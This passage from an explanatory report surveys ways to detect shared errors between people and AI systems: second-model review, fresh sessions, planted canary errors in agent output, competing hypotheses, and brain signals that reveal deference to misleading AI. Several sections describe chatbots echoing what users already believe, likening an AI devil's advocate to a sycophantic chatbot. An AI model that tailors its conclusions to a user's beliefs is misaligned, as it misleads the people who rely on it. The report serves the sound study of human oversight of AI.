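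*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and for more accurate models. On one set of tests, the rate was about 60 per cent. With four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of the agreement may be due to the questions rather than a weakness peculiar to AI.

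Even checking with a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" at grading text against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. The researchers could not tell how much of this overlap came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders whose marks were treated as correct.

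A second model can find errors that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One such review combined with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent, a significant improvement.

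GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. A weaker model from another company scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work. The answer key was in Korean, and 20 of the 30 fresh reviews by Claude in one round were in English, so the automatic scorer may have missed some of their correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of a second model. Song also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output.

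### Starting again without the earlier conversation

A reviewer in a fresh session has not seen the discussion that produced a conclusion, so using one is the software counterpart of blind verification. This should help, because a chatbot's earlier replies strongly influenced its later ones in the donated chat logs.

Song's results are less encouraging. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude scored 28.6 per cent in a fresh session and 27.1 per cent in the session where it had written the text, which was not a significant difference. But a second review in the old session scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than a fresh session, so repeating "are you sure?" in the same session is a poor check.

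The reviewers in Song's experiment were looking for errors planted in documents, not for a false belief that a user had spent hours encouraging. A fresh session might help more with such a belief, but the experiment can't show whether it would. A fresh session also offers no protection if the new reviewer receives a summary that already contains the conclusion. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a chain of AI reviewers could see one another's verdicts, and the later reviewers only confirmed the earlier verdicts.

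### Competing hypotheses and devil's advocates

Intelligence analysts use a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they list several explanations and assess how well each piece of evidence fits each one. They discard evidence that fits all of them equally well, because its likelihood ratio is one. The KGB would have discarded the blood drives it tracked if it had used this technique.

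Listing alternatives does not ensure that people consider them. The closest test comes from Shi and colleagues, who showed people three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short argument, in random order and without revealing which one the model preferred. When the preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one 11 per cent of the time in a test of spotting deception by AI and 16 per cent in a test about values, both below the one in three expected from picking at random among three different answers.

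People may have preferred the model's top choice because it came with the most persuasive argument, or because the reasons that led the model to choose it also appealed to them. In either case, a list of alternatives from a single model is a weak check on that model. The method raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but accuracy fell by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

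A devil's advocate, human or AI, argues against the current belief whether or not it is true, so the objection itself is not evidence. In this respect an AI devil's advocate resembles a sycophantic chatbot, since both choose what to say according to what the user believes. The objection becomes useful if it leads to a fact that someone can check.

In Batista and Griffiths's number game, examples chosen without regard to people's guesses helped more than examples chosen to contradict those guesses. An organisation may therefore learn more from a random sample of the raw evidence than from someone assigned to argue the opposing view. The dissent aboard the USS Sides was better still, because it was based on the ship's own radar.

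### Planted errors and the airport experience

Airports have long tested whether screeners are still looking. Many X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. When a screener spots one, the machine identifies it as a test. Many airports follow a European Union rule that screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

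Planted threats may also improve attention. People tend to overlook things that rarely appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of Ls for an occasional T. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 planted ones and pointed each out afterwards, and false alarms did not increase.

The benefit was narrow. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they became no better at finding Os. In a later experiment with an eye tracker, planting targets raised the detection rate from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, but students did not examine more of the screen. They looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often.

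Planting errors in an AI system's output has a serious limitation. Reviewers who often see invented citations will probably get better at spotting them, but they may get no better at noticing when a correct citation supports a conclusion that they themselves gave the system.

The tests also have to look real. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners examined a sample of the images, they judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65 per cent of the images of loose items in trays and 8 per cent of the images of bags. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they detect real threats.

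Even a long-established programme can lapse without many people noticing. *Aviation Security* (GAO, 2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14 per cent of American airports had submitted no results in the 2013 financial year. Officials blamed software problems that had kept the feature switched off on some new machines, and older machines that could not send their results automatically. GAO recommended that every airport submit complete results, and has since closed the recommendation as implemented.

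Reliable scores need many tests. If a screener really catches 88 per cent of threats, a score based on ten planted images will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and one based on 100 images by about three. An airport can collect 100 results fairly quickly, but a team that approves a few AI recommendations a week can't collect them that fast.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses them might need a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores instead of their judgement. In military or medical work, somebody could also act on the planted error. An X-ray machine can show that the image was a test before the bag moves on, but a false aircraft on a warship's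 display could start a real engagement, so tests of that kind should be run only in exercises.

A missed canary reveals deference but not a loop, because the error came from the tester rather than from the reviewer's belief. To look for a loop, testers would also have to plant a belief. They could give an AI system the same raw records twice, once with a note that the user suspects a break-in and once with a note that the user does not. If the conclusion changes with the note, the system's agreement with its real users is weak evidence that they are right. Lopez and colleagues did something similar when they showed models physicians' correct and incorrect answers. The test takes only minutes, because software, unlike a colleague, can start again with no memory of the first attempt.

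### Reading doubt from brain signals

The methods so far rely on what people write, say or choose. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, instead used brain activity to try to detect when a person had followed a misleading AI even though their brain had registered the right answer.

Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a simulated drone fly over dark countryside. Each time an object came into view, they had about two and a half seconds to decide whether it was a target. An AI marked the object red for a target or blue for a non-target. One version marked it immediately and was right 78 per cent of the time, while the other took roughly a second or more and was right 90 per cent.

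When the fast AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent. With the slow AI it fell to 61.1 per cent, perhaps because they had time to form their own impression first. The two versions also differed in reliability, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

The researchers recorded electrical activity from each person's scalp and trained a classifier to use it to tell whether the object was a target. When the fast AI misled people, this classifier was right 70.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then combined the individual recordings into simulated teams. When the fast AI gave wrong advice, teams of eight that weighted each member's answer by response time were right 74.1 per cent of the time. Adding the brain signals raised this to 81.8 per cent. With the slow AI, teams of eight reached 100 per cent without the brain signals.

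This result is interesting but a long way from a working alarm. No team worked together, and the 11.7 million simulated decisions all came from the same 17 people. The software chose the part of the session and the response-time limit at which each person's signals were clearest. If it used the test trials to make that choice, the reported accuracy is too high. The description of the experiment is inconsistent, since one passage has everyone working under a high workload throughout and another has them alternating between low and high.

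The method could detect an error only when the person's brain has picked up the right answer from the scene, as may happen when someone looks at a vehicle on the ground. If an analyst has read ten reports that all rest on the same false document, there is no correct perception for the electrodes to detect.

Response times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the material becomes more complex. Reviewers may also speed up with practice, so a change in timing is a reason to look more closely but not evidence of an error.

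### What the methods cost and where people have tested them

The times below are rough estimates.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Time needed | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence log | Confidence that exceeds its sources | False sources and hidden links between them | A minute or so per entry | Apparently none |
| Source tags and consistency checks | Repeated data and overconfident estimates | Errors in the original data | Little for sensors, minutes per claim for text | Established for sensors, apparently none for chat logs |
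| Correlation between errors | Mistakes that person and machine share | Mistakes that nobody discovers | Weeks to years of results | Research data |
| Second model or fresh session | Slips that the first reviewer overlooked | Errors that the reviewers share | Minutes | Laboratory, with mixed results |
| Competing hypotheses or devil's advocate | Evidence that fits several explanations | Explanations that nobody lists | Minutes to hours | Laboratory tests of similar methods, with mixed results |
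| Planted errors | People who have stopped checking | Errors unlike the planted ones | Seconds per test, plus preparation | Routine at airports, only proposed for AI agents |
| Brain signals | Responses that conflict with what a person saw | False beliefs that do not come from the scene | Fitting and calibrating equipment for each person | Laboratory, with simulated teams |

Covariance intersection is not in the table because it only limits the damage when engineers cannot rule out double counting, and does not detect whether double counting has occurred.

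Most of these methods help only before or after a crisis. The crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes between the false F-14 report and the launch, which was not enough time to fill in a log or consult a second team. But somebody could have asked which reports came from an instrument and which repeated another report. That question would have traced the claim that the aircraft was an F-14 back to a single Mode II reply.
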